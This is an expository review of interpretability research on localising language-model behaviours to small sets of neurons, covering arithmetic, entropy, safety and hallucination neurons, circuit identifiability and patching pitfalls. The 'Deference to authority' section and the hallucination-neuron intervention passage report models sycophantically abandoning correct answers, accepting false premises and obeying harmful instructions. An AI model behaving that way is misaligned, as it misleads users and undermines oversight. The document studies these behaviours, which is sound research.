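Each neuron's activation rises and falls as the sum grows, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. A neuron with period 10 responds the same way to sums of 4, 14 and 24. For 18 + 4, the neurons with period 2 encode that the answer is even, those with period 5 encode that it leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, and the neurons with other periods narrow the answer to 22. When Feucht and colleagues removed only the two neurons with period 2, probability moved to neighbouring answers, which are odd when the right answer is even.

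Whether these neurons are specialised depends on how one describes their job. A researcher who had studied only months might have called them month neurons, yet removing them also damaged addition, weekdays and hours. "Addition neurons" is a better name, but all four tasks involve adding, so the experiments can't show what else the neurons do. The set is probably incomplete too. With only the 28 running, most of the errors were on sums of two large numbers, as one would expect if some neurons with long periods fell below the threshold.

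In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found a much larger set of neurons in Llama-3-8B, the previous version of the model. They used activation patching to rank neurons by their effect on the answers to simple arithmetic problems. For each of the four operations, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, or about 3,200 in total, were enough to preserve most of the model's performance.

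Nikankin and colleagues describe these neurons as a "bag of heuristics". On "226 − 68 =", for example, one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. Each neuron raises the logit of the correct answer, 158, only slightly, but together they make it the highest. The researchers could assign 91% of the neurons to at least one such rule, although they wrote the list of rules after looking at the neurons' activity.

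Removing all the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy on the sums to which the rule applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from a baseline of 95%. Accuracy fell less on other sums. Nikankin and colleagues say it didn't fall further because several other rules support each answer and some neurons are inactive on sums that fit their rule. Only about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it.

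The two counts, 28 and 3,200, can both be right because the studies counted different things. Feucht and colleagues looked for the neurons that write the sum in one layer. Nikankin and colleagues looked at 16 layers and counted every neuron with a large enough effect on the answer, including those that only prepare information for later layers. Their sums also ran up to 1,000. The number of "arithmetic neurons" in the model depends on how much of the computation a researcher wants to account for.

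In *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026) ablated a different kind of unit, the individual coordinates of what the MLP layers add to the residual stream, first in large groups and then in smaller ones. In models with up to 7 billion parameters, ablating all the units they had identified removed at least 97.6% of the correct arithmetic answers. It also corrected up to 72.8% of the wrong answers, so these units had contributed to the model's mistakes on some sums. A few dominant units often affected the same sums as many weaker ones, and could hide the weaker units' effects. The result is striking because these coordinates, unlike neurons, have no nonlinear function of their own to set them apart, yet some still strongly affect the behaviour.

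### Confidence and rare words

Some neurons have a specific function across all kinds of text. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examines six "entropy neurons" in the last layer of GPT-2 Small. Entropy here measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so high entropy means low confidence.

Entropy neurons have large output weights but almost no direct effect on the logits. The model's final step converts GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional residual stream into logits, and about a dozen of those dimensions have almost no effect on the result. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into these dimensions. They still affect the logits indirectly, because the stream is rescaled before the final step, and a large value in one of these dimensions shrinks everything else. If the only two candidate words have logits of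 4 and 2, the first has a probability of 88%. Halving both logits lowers this to 73% without changing which word is ahead.

Stolfo and colleagues tested this explanation by ablating the neurons while holding the rescaling factor fixed. Fixing the factor removed all but a small fraction of the ablation's usual effect for some entropy neurons, but made no significant difference for 100 random neurons. They also gave the model passages of 100 tokens repeated twice. The model becomes very confident on the second pass because it can copy the first. Preventing one entropy neuron from rising above its first-pass average cut the entropy on the second pass by up to 70%, so the neuron normally holds the model's confidence down. This increases the loss slightly when the model is right but reduces it a lot when the model is confidently wrong.

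Entropy neurons specialise by function and hardly at all by subject, so comparing the damage across languages or topics could easily miss them. Stolfo and colleagues found them in several other models, including the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. They also found "token frequency neurons", which raise or lower each token's logit according to how common the token is.

*Emergent Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025) extended this work to rare words. Liu and colleagues fixed each neuron in the last layer of Pythia-410M at its average and measured how much the loss on rare words changed. The most influential 1.7% stood out, and 87.4% had a negligible effect. This is good evidence that influence is concentrated in a few neurons, but weaker evidence that those neurons are specialised, because the ranking used only rare words and a neuron that mattered equally for every word would have come near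 the top. The paper describes the neurons as a coordinated subnetwork, but in the five models tested, the average correlation between the activations of two neurons in the same group never exceeded 0.052. Liu and colleagues expect other layers to be involved too, but did not examine them.

### How small is a small set?

Safety neurons are the largest of these sets. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, report that intervening on about 5% of a model's neurons can restore 90% of its safety performance. In a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B, 5% would be about 23,000 neurons. The evidence on whether these neurons do anything else is mixed. Chen and colleagues found that they overlap considerably with the neurons that matter most for helpfulness, though the patterns of activity differ between safety and helpfulness. But *Targeted Interpretable Safety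 Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) reports that disabling the safety neurons it identified had no more effect on general abilities than disabling random neurons from the same layers.

The table below gives each set as a share of all the MLP neurons in its model.

| Set | Model | Neurons | Share of all neurons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One context neuron (Gurnee and colleagues) | Pythia-6.9B | 1 | 0.0002% |
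| The French neuron (Gurnee and colleagues) | Pythia-70M | 1 | 0.008% |
| Agreement with "an" (Shilov and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 0.001% |
| Addition (Feucht and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B | 28 | 0.006% |
| Entropy neurons studied (Stolfo and colleagues) | GPT-2 Small | 6 | 0.02% |
| Most influential on rare words (Liu and colleagues) | Pythia-410M | about 70 | 0.07% |
| Heuristics for one operation (Nikankin and colleagues) | Llama-3-8B | 3,200 | 0.7% |
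| Safety neurons (Chen and colleagues) | several models | varies | about 5% |

The largest share is more than 20,000 times the smallest, so "a small set of neurons" can mean a set that one person could examine in an afternoon or one too large for anyone to read through. The shares for addition, entropy and rare words may also be too low, because each study's neurons came from a single layer, while the shares here are fractions of all the neurons in the model.

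### A census over ten million prompts

All of these researchers chose a behaviour first and then looked for its neurons. Shilov and colleagues started with the neurons instead. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts, mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical pages, and looked for groups of neurons that kept appearing together. They found the six neurons for "an" this way.

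For each prompt, the researchers listed the five most important neurons in each of the first 30 layers, using the score based on activation and sensitivity. They then linked two neurons if both were listed for the same prompts much more often than their separate frequencies would predict. To divide the linked neurons into groups, they used a standard algorithm for finding communities in networks. They ran it at six settings, from coarse to fine, and kept groups of up to 128 neurons.

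Finally, they tested the groups on about nine million new prompts, using the three ablation scores for necessity, sufficiency and layer importance. They counted a prompt as explained if some group passed all three tests in at least one layer. By this standard, the groups explained 10.3% of prompts. This is a weak sense of "explained", because a group needs to account only for what the tested MLP layers contribute.

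Some groups will pass by luck, because the method tries many groups in many combinations of layers. Shilov and colleagues estimated how often this happens by swapping neurons between groups within each layer, which preserved the groups' sizes and how often each neuron appeared. In a smaller run based on one million prompts, the shuffled groups explained 2.9% of prompts and the original groups 9.9%, so most of the coverage is not due to luck, though some of it may be.

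The share of prompts explained fell as the criterion became stricter. A single group of neurons accounted for at least four layers at once on 8.7% of prompts, and for at least twelve on 3.3%. Groups limited to 16 neurons still explained at least one layer on 6.7% of prompts.

A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, then sorted 5,281 of the groups by what they appeared to do:

| Apparent function | Share of explained prompts | Share of groups |
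| --- | --- | --- |
| Common phrases | 31.3% | 42.3% |
| Token suppression | 19.6% | 19.5% |
| Formatting | 19.4% | 9.3% |
| Grammar | 15.3% | 2.9% |
| Completing parts of words | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| Topic | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | 2.9% | 3.7% |
| Other | 2.5% | 5.3% |

The first four classes cover about 86% of the explained prompts. A typical phrase group promotes "each" where "each other" is coming. A typical suppression group has two neurons in layer 29 that suppress the word "fraction". Removing them raised the probability of "fractions" after "we could conceivably give" from 0.21 to 0.74. The retrieval and computation class, which includes recalling facts, copying from the text and arithmetic, is much closer to what people usually want to localise. The sorted groups came from a single setting that explained 5.7% of prompts, so this class covers less than 0.2% of all the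 prompts tested. Shilov and colleagues warn that the model's labels may be wrong or too broad.

They also argue that 10.3% is not an upper limit on how much of the model's behaviour small groups of neurons can explain. The prompts may contain too few examples of a behaviour, the importance score may miss the neurons behind it, or the algorithm may fail to group them. The method also examines only the last token of each prompt. In "2+5=", some neurons may process the 2 and the 5 at those tokens, and the search would miss them.

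Some of these limits probably matter more than others. Running the algorithm at 14 settings instead of six raised coverage only from 10.28% to 10.37%, so finer tuning of that step is unlikely to help much. Using ten times as many prompts also seems to have made little difference, since coverage in the smaller run was 9.9%, although the two runs were not identical. Restricting the search to the last token looks more serious, because it excludes whole types of computation. The search found nothing that passed on the remaining 90% of prompts, but that is not evidence that most behaviour is distributed.

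### Deference to authority

Attempts to localise a behaviour can also fail. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied how a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model responds to a misleading appeal to authority. They gave it 398 multiple-choice questions, with and without a note saying that a Stanford professor favoured a particular wrong answer. On 48 questions, the model answered correctly without the note but chose the professor's answer with it.

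The researchers tried to find where in the model this happens by patching activations from the run without the note into the run with it. They measured how far each patch restored the original preference:

R = (m_patched − m_hinted) / (m_clean − m_hinted)

Here m is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the professor's answer. If m is 3 without the note, −1 with it and 1 after patching, then R = (1 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5. A location counted as specific to deference only if patching it restored more on questions where the note had changed the answer than on comparable questions where it hadn't.

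The only positive result among the seven tests came from a scan over six layers and the last 24 tokens, which picked out the locations that best separated 33 changed answers from 33 unchanged ones. Any scan of that many locations will find some that separate the answers well by chance. The difference disappeared when Li and colleagues patched the selected locations together. It also disappeared when they chose locations on some questions and tested them on others. Without these two checks, they could have reported the scan result as a localisation.

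The researchers suggest that susceptibility to authority may be spread across the model and vary with context, or that their methods may be too limited to find where it is. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. R is an awkward measure here because its denominator varies between questions and the researchers clipped R to between 0 and 1. They also searched locations defined by layer and token, not groups of individual neurons. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so by the last 24 tokens the professor's influence may already be present in hundreds of words of the model's own text.

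### Easier to localise, or easier to find?

Most of the behaviours traced to a few neurons concern a single next token, and a short, explicit rule often determines what that token should be. Deference to authority, by contrast, develops over a long passage of reasoning and depends on how the model interprets each question. This difference suggests, but does not establish, that networks give simple, frequent behaviours their own neurons and spread all others across many neurons.

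Setting neurons aside for one function uses up capacity but protects that function from interference by others, which may be why some behaviours depend on only a few neurons. Shilov and colleagues speculate that this is worthwhile for computations that the model uses often and must get exactly right, such as closing a bracket. Gurnee and colleagues make a similar argument about context neurons, and cite small artificial models in which the most common and most important features get their own dimensions while rarer features share dimensions.

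The census would have found mostly frequent, simple behaviours even if rare and complex ones were just as localised. Shilov and colleagues linked two neurons only if they had appeared together on at least five prompts, judged every group by its effect on one token, and measured success by number of prompts, which favours frequent behaviours. They also added about half a million prompts aimed at behaviours that they already knew small groups of neurons could carry. They acknowledge that their method discovers frequent behaviours more easily. The published case studies are also biased, because researchers tend to pick tasks with a clear right answer and are less likely to publish failed searches.

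The evidence that simple behaviours depend on a few neurons is better than the evidence that frequent ones do. A behaviour doesn't have to be frequent to depend on a few neurons. Phrases make up 42% of the groups in the census, and most individual phrases are rare. The need to suppress the word "fraction" is also rare, and questions about six months after August can't be common either, although the model answers them with neurons it also uses for ordinary addition. There is no comparable set of counterexamples for simplicity, but there has also been no fair test. A fair test would require choosing behaviours in advance that are equally common but differ in complexity, and searching for all of them with a method that can follow a computation across many tokens.

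## Why the neurons a search selects may not be the only ones

The third premise of the localisation argument is that the search finds the units that produce a behaviour and not stand-ins for them. This can be false even when the search succeeds. Hallucination neurons are a good test of the premise because other researchers have re-examined the original claim. A hallucination is a plausible, confident answer that is false. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that in each of six language models, fewer than one in a thousand neurons were enough to predict whether an answer was a hallucination.

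### How the probe selects neurons

Gao and colleagues took general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA dataset and asked a model each one ten times. They kept 1,000 questions that it answered correctly every time and 1,000 that it answered incorrectly every time, with no replies such as "I don't know". They then used GPT-4o to mark the tokens that made up the answer itself, such as a name or a date.

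On each token, they measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output:

CETT_j = ‖z_j w_j‖ / ‖h‖

Here z_j is the activation of neuron j, w_j is the column of weights through which it writes to the residual stream, and h is the full output of the MLP layer. A neuron that writes a vector of length 0.2 in a layer whose output has length 10 scores 0.02. The score does not depend on the vector's direction, so a neuron that makes the right answer more likely and one that makes it less likely can score the same.

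Each response provided two training examples, one with the average scores on the answer tokens and one with the averages on all other tokens. Examples from the answer tokens of hallucinations were labelled positive (y = 1), and all others were labelled negative (y = 0). Including the answer tokens of correct responses among the negatives discourages the probe from choosing neurons that are active whenever the model states a fact.

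The probe is a logistic regression with a weight θ_j for each neuron. Training minimises

−Σ_i [ y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i) ] + λ Σ_j |θ_j|

where p_i is the probability of hallucination that the probe gives to example i. The first sum grows as the predictions get worse. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows with the size of every weight, so a neuron keeps a weight only if its help with prediction outweighs the penalty. The neurons with positive weights are the hallucination neurons, or H-neurons.

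The selected neurons made up between about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 3,000 of a model's neurons, or about nine in Llama-3.1-8B. On new TriviaQA answers, half of them hallucinations, probes trained on these neurons were right 70% to 84% of the time, depending on the model. On biomedical questions, they were right 66% to 76% of the time. Gao and colleagues also trained probes on equal numbers of random neurons, which scored 56% to 68% on TriviaQA, where guessing would score 50%. The selected neurons are clearly better detectors, but even a few random ones carry some of the signal.

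### Two nearly identical neurons

Suppose that two neurons, A and B, always have the same score, and that the probe predicts best when their weights add up to 2. The probe could give A all the weight, split it equally, or give A 0.5 and B 1.5. The L1 penalty adds up the sizes of the weights, so it is the same for all three splits. The alternative L2 penalty adds up the squares of the weights, which gives 4, 2 and 2.5, so it is lowest for the equal split.

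Real neurons are never exactly identical. Suppose that B's score is 1% higher than A's on every training example. A weight of 1.98 on B then has the same effect as a weight of 2 on A, so the L1 probe puts all the weight on B. If a different sample of questions gave A the 1% advantage, the probe would select A instead. The L2 weights barely change, at about 0.99 for A and 1.00 for B.

If later layers respond to A's output and ignore B's, the probe will still select B, but suppressing B will do nothing.

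### The retest

Cavus and colleagues repeated the search, with some changes, in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, and in its medical version, MedGemma. They used TriviaQA, the biomedical questions in BioASQ, and NQ-Open, a set of general questions from the web. They measured how well the probe detected hallucinations by AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen hallucination higher than a randomly chosen correct answer, which is 0.5 by chance.

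The detection result replicated. In Gemma, nine neurons reached 0.811 on TriviaQA, eight reached 0.974 on BioASQ, and four reached 0.628 on NQ-Open. MedGemma's results were slightly lower on all three. Cavus and colleagues write that their results on TriviaQA and BioASQ exceed the original ones, but the margins aren't directly comparable because theirs is AUROC minus 0.5, while the original is the difference in accuracy between selected and random neurons.

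They then applied five diagnostics to find out whether the selected neurons were the only ones that would do. The first three are statistical:

1. Count the selected neurons whose scores have a correlation above 0.7 with those of an unselected neuron. More than about 30% is a warning sign.
2. Repeat the search on five random resamples of the training data. Measure the overlap between two selections by dividing the number of neurons they share by the number that appear in either. An average below 0.7 is a warning sign.
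3. Retrain the probe with an L2 penalty and check how many of the selected neurons are among its top-ranked ones. Less than half is a warning sign.

Gemma's neurons failed all three on every set of questions. (The TriviaQA figures come from a separate run that selected ten neurons.)

| Questions | Neurons selected | Correlated above 0.7 with an unselected neuron | Average overlap between resamples | Also among L2's top neurons |
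| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

The cut-offs are rules of thumb, as Cavus and colleagues say, and some of these failures are milder than they look. Two selections of ten neurons with an overlap of 0.47 have about six in common, so the search is far from random. At a correlation of 0.7, one neuron accounts for only about half of the variance in the other, so many of the 19 correlated neurons may have no near-copy. There is also no comparison figure for randomly chosen neurons, most of which might have a correlated partner too. The same correlations partly cause the disagreement with L2. If ten near-copies share a weight of 2 equally, each gets 0.2 and ranks below an unrelated neuron with a weight of 0.3.

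The fifth diagnostic, which compares selections across datasets and models, provides the most direct evidence that other neurons could also work. The sets selected in Gemma for BioASQ and NQ-Open did not overlap, yet the probe trained on NQ-Open detected hallucinations on BioASQ with an AUROC of 0.809. This was lower than the 0.969 of BioASQ's own probe but far above chance. Two sets that share no neurons can therefore both detect hallucinations on BioASQ. No neuron appeared in all three of Gemma's sets, although one in layer 16 appeared in its TriviaQA and BioASQ sets and in MedGemma's BioASQ set.

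Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found much weaker transfer over a wider range of tasks. They trained probes in five models on general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and computer code. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. When they retrained the probes with different random seeds, the selected neurons had an average overlap of 0.467, close to the figures for Gemma. They conclude that hallucination isn't a single mechanism. But they counted any wrong answer as a hallucination, including a misjudged moral question or a missed security flaw in code, so the poor transfer may show only that different kinds of mistake look different inside the model.

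### What suppressing the neurons does

To test whether H-neurons affect behaviour, Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. They measured how often the model accepted a false premise, followed misleading information in the prompt, abandoned a correct answer when the user doubted it, or obeyed a harmful instruction. Compliance generally rose with the factor, by an average of about 3 percentage points per unit in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. They concluded that these neurons drive a general tendency towards "over-compliance", and that hallucination is one form of it.

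They compared the selected neurons with random ones for detection but reported no such comparison for these interventions. Tripling the activations of other neurons might have had similar effects. They also chose the penalty's strength partly by how well the model answered TriviaQA questions with the selected neurons suppressed. Because suppression results influenced which neurons they selected, good performance on TriviaQA under suppression is not independent evidence that the neurons do little else.

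The fourth diagnostic supplies the missing comparison, with random neurons from the same layers. Cavus and colleagues measured the share of 500 questions that each model answered correctly:

| Model and questions | Intact | Selected neurons suppressed | Random neurons suppressed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 49.6% | 47.2% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma, BioASQ | 48.6% | 47.7% | 50.4% |

In Gemma, suppressing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, and suppressing random ones lowered it by 1.4. Only the one-point difference, or five questions out of 500, might be specific to the selected neurons. In MedGemma, suppressing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, but suppressing random ones raised it by 1.8, so suppressing arbitrary neurons can change accuracy by at least that much.

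Cavus and colleagues describe the effect as statistically significant and beyond the random baseline. But their significance test compares the suppressed model with the intact one, and they give no spread for the random neurons. The test therefore shows that suppressing the selected neurons has an effect, but not that the effect is larger than that of suppressing others.

Accuracy is also hard to interpret here. Suppressing the neurons produced fewer correct answers, although one might expect more if the neurons cause hallucinations. The model may have replaced some lucky guesses with refusals, which count as wrong. General damage to the model would also lower accuracy, and Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test for it. They did not measure compliance either, so the claim about over-compliance remains largely untested. The neurons are still a good detector for factual questions.

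### Several circuits for one behaviour

A search can also have several answers for reasons other than an L1 penalty. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of a neural network are identifiable in a similar sense. They trained networks small enough to search exhaustively.

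One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Eighty-five of its possible circuits could each reproduce its behaviour perfectly on their own. On average, the neurons in each circuit could be read as logic gates in 536 consistent ways. Some of these readings describe different algorithms. For example, a network could compute XOR as "either input, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

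Méloux and colleagues also searched in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so causal tests did not settle which algorithm the network used.

Many of the 85 circuits presumably differ by only a connection or two, so the count exaggerates the number of distinct explanations. Spare capacity may also raise the count, since training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. Language models share their neurons among many tasks, so they may have fewer explanations too. But larger networks had more explanations, and the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues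 accept that large models may differ, but argue that someone would have to show why.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found a similar result in GPT-2, using the task in which the model must complete "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They trained a mask that keeps some of the connections between the model's components and sets the others to zero, then trained a second mask with a penalty for reusing connections the first had kept. The resulting circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. Each circuit alone gave the correct name the higher probability every time. They also found a circuit with three connections, and after deleting any one of the three, they could find another good circuit.

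Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that these circuits differ from the backups that take over after an ablation, because several of them support the task in the intact model. But in their results, deleting the first circuit lowers accuracy to 46%, about what guessing between two names would give, even though 93% of the second circuit remains. Either the shared connections are important or the second circuit works properly only when much of the model is switched off. If the latter is true, the model could use the second circuit to do the task but may not normally do so.

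Circuits can be useful even if they aren't unique. Méloux and colleagues point out that one could accept any explanation that predicts the model's behaviour or helps people control it. Hu and colleagues cite cases in which a circuit's algorithm stayed much the same while the components that carried it out changed. These cases support explanations of how a model does a task, but localisation claims are about where the model does it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews evidence that models sometimes run several imperfect copies of an algorithm in parallel, in which case the model does the task in more than one place.

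### The patching illusion

A search for directions can go wrong in a further way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching a direction can change a model's behaviour as expected even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. They give the example of a network with one input x and three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x) and y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

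The output y always equals x, and only the third unit transmits x. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero.

If we run the network on x = 5, record the activations' value along the direction (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), and patch it into a run on x = 1, the value rises from 1/√2 to 5/√2. This adds (2, 2, 0) to the hidden units and changes them from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the patch had transferred the input. The patch took information about x from the first unit and changed the output through the second, although neither unit normally carries x to the output. Patching any single unit gives the correct result here, so the problem mainly affects features.

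GPT-2 has plenty of room for such directions. Its MLP layers have 3,072 neurons but write to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of the neurons' activation space cannot affect the output. On the "Mary and John" task, Makelov and colleagues trained two directions to carry the order of the names, one in an MLP layer and one in the residual stream. They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name:

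| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole layer or stream | −8% | 123.6% |

Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average. The three tests agree for the residual stream. In the MLP layer, most of the effect depends on activity that normally can't influence the output, and patching the entire layer has a slight opposite effect. An effective direction could be found even after the layer's weights were replaced with random numbers.

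Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the second test also rejects correct directions. In the three-unit network, the third unit is the real route from input to output. Removing the disconnected part of its direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching this raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. They add that patching the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of GPT-2's predictions, which they regard as finding nothing. In their view, such directions reflect how networks distribute information, and "illusion" is the wrong word for them.

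They are right that the second test can't prove an illusion. The third is harder to dismiss because it doesn't require dividing the direction into parts. If the layer normally carried the order of the names, patching all of it should have helped. The layer could contain two copies of the information that cancel out, but Makelov and colleagues think MLP layers are unlikely to do this in general. They also consider a 46.7% shift large for one component, since several usually contribute to the same signal. For localisation, whether the result is called an illusion matters less than whether the direction normally controls the behaviour or is merely able to.

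### Assumptions that papers leave out

Each of these problems violates an identification assumption, a condition that must hold for a result to support a causal claim. One such assumption is that a patch does not activate a pathway that is normally inactive. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten interpretability papers, including some of the best known. None had a section stating its identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five treated a measure of success, such as the size of a patch's effect, as support for a causal claim without separately stating what else must be true, and three did so in part. The two that did not were about how such methods fail, and one was the paper on the patching illusion.

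A larger audit of 30 papers also found no such section, and found the substitution in 19 to 26 papers, depending on how the researchers resolved disagreements. This adds little because the coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, so they couldn't tell whether a paper had a particular section. The smaller audit is reasonable evidence that influential papers omit their assumptions, but it can't show how common the omission is because it used one coder and a hand-picked sample.

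### Controls for a localisation claim

There are too many possible sets of neurons for any experiment to prove that one set is unique. Researchers can still rule out the likeliest alternatives:

- **Repeat the search on resampled data and on reworded prompts.** *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports average overlaps of only 0.30 to 0.66 between circuits for different versions of the same task. In one case, a circuit from one version had a faithfulness score of 39% on another version, where that version's own circuit scored 93%.
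- **Intervene on the selected neurons' closest correlates.** If suppressing unselected neurons works equally well, the search has found one option among several. Cavus and colleagues propose this control but have not yet run it.
- **Use many random sets from the same layers.** The significance test should compare the selected set with these sets directly, and not only with the intact model.
- **Keep the final intervention test out of the search.** Any data that helped to choose the neurons, or the strength of the penalty, can't also confirm the choice.
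- **For a direction, patch the whole component too.** A large effect from the direction and none from the component suggests a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.
- **Compare the set with those for other behaviours.** *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that in Gemma 2 models, one method produced circuits of large components that overlapped by 0.62 to 1.00 between any two tasks. Circuits of neurons overlapped by at most 0.19, except for two closely related tasks.
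- **Predict what should stay the same.** Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation that a unit is supposed to perform, then working out which quantities an intervention should change and which it should leave alone.
- **State the assumptions and what would follow if they were false.** Lin and Liu also ask researchers to test at least one of them.

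## What sparse coding claims, and why it allows more features than dimensions

Sparse coding, the second premise of the localisation argument, got its standard mathematical form from research on vision. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, conjectured that natural images have sparse structure, meaning that a few elements from a large set are enough to describe any one image. They wrote a patch of an image, I, as a sum of patterns φ_i, each multiplied by a coefficient a_i, and looked for the patterns and coefficients with the lowest cost:

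cost = Σ_x,y [ I(x,y) − Σ_i a_i φ_i(x,y) ]² + λ Σ_i S(a_i / σ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the real patch and the rebuilt one, summed over all pixels. The second term is the sparsity penalty, where S is a function that grows with the size of the coefficient, such as |x| or log(1 + x²), and σ is a scaling constant. The constant λ sets how much extra error is acceptable in exchange for less activity.

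Suppose two codes rebuild a patch equally well, one with coefficients of 5 and 0 and the other with 3 and 4. The squares add to 25 in both. With S = |x| and σ = 1, the first code has a penalty of 5 and the second a penalty of 7. With log(1 + x²), the penalties are 3.3 and 5.1. The code that uses one pattern has the lower penalty in both cases. The |x| version is the L1 penalty that selected the hallucination neurons, applied here to activity instead of a probe's weights.

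Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns on 16 × 16-pixel patches from ten photographs of natural scenes. For each patch, the algorithm found the best coefficients for the current patterns, and after every 100 patches it adjusted the patterns slightly to lower the average cost. After about 400,000 patches, most of the patterns had become small, oriented bars and edges. They resembled the stimuli that excite simple cells in the primary visual cortex (V1), whereas most patterns from principal component analysis (PCA) did not.

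A code trained under a sparsity penalty will be fairly sparse whatever the data, so its sparsity alone is weak evidence for the conjecture. Even random patterns gave coefficients that clustered around zero, with a kurtosis (a measure of how sharply a distribution peaks) of 7. With the learned patterns the kurtosis was 20, which suggests that they captured structure in the images. The algorithm also recovered the true components of artificial images that Olshausen and Field had built from a few known patterns.

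A sparse autoencoder minimises the same two terms, with a language model's activations in place of the image. It computes the coefficients in one step with a trained encoder, whereas Olshausen and Field's algorithm solved a new optimisation problem for every image patch.

### Four kinds of sparseness

People use "sparse" for at least four properties of a network:

| Kind | What there are few of | A simple measure |
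| --- | --- | --- |
| Population sparseness | Units active on one input | Share of units that are active |
| Lifetime sparseness | Inputs that activate one unit | Share of inputs on which the unit is active |
| Causal sparseness | Units that matter to the output on one input | Share of units that the model needs to keep its prediction |
| Sparse weights | Connections between units | Share of weights that are not zero |

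For the first two, neuroscientists often use a formula from Vinje and Gallant, which takes account of how strongly the units respond:

s = [ 1 − (Σ_i r_i)² / (N Σ_i r_i²) ] / (1 − 1/N)

As *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* explains, the formula gives population sparseness if r_i is the response of unit i to a single stimulus and N is the number of units. It gives lifetime sparseness if r_i is one unit's response to stimulus i and N is the number of stimuli. If only one of four units responds, s is 1. If two respond equally, it is 0.67, and if all four do, it is 0. (The responses can't be negative, so for a neuron whose activation can fall below zero one would use its absolute value.)

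Population sparseness can occur without lifetime sparseness, and vice versa. If the same unit out of ten is active on every input and the other nine never are, only 10% of the units are active at a time, but the active one has no lifetime sparseness. If all ten are active on one input in a hundred and silent on the rest, each has high lifetime sparseness, but there is no population sparseness on that one input. A researcher needs population sparseness to shorten the list of candidate units for a given prediction, and lifetime sparseness to label those units from the texts that activate them.

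Whether a response counts as sparse can depend on the measure. Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013), in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, distinguish the share of units that are inactive from the degree to which a few units dominate the response. Suppose one unit out of 1,000 has an activation of 1 and the rest have 0.001. The formula gives 0.997, which is almost perfectly sparse, but the share of inactive units is 0% because no unit is at exactly zero. Counting units as active only above 0.01 raises that share to 99.9%.

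Zylberberg and DeWeese also distinguish the claim that a network is sparse from the claim that it is sparser than another. Recordings from young ferrets had shown activity in V1 becoming less sparse as the animals matured, which seemed to contradict sparse coding. Zylberberg and DeWeese showed that sparse coding models can also become less sparse as they learn realistic patterns. This happens when a model starts out sparser than the state in which it settles, and that final state can still be sparse. Researchers have not agreed on how sparse a code must be to count as sparse.

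Measuring causal sparseness requires an intervention. Putting each unit's effect on the prediction into the same formula can mislead when units are redundant, because the effects are measured one unit at a time. Each of the six neurons for "an" would show an effect close to zero. The size of the smallest sufficient set is a better measure, though that set is much harder to find. For "an", ten neurons sufficed, about 0.01% of those in their six layers, and a smaller set may exist.

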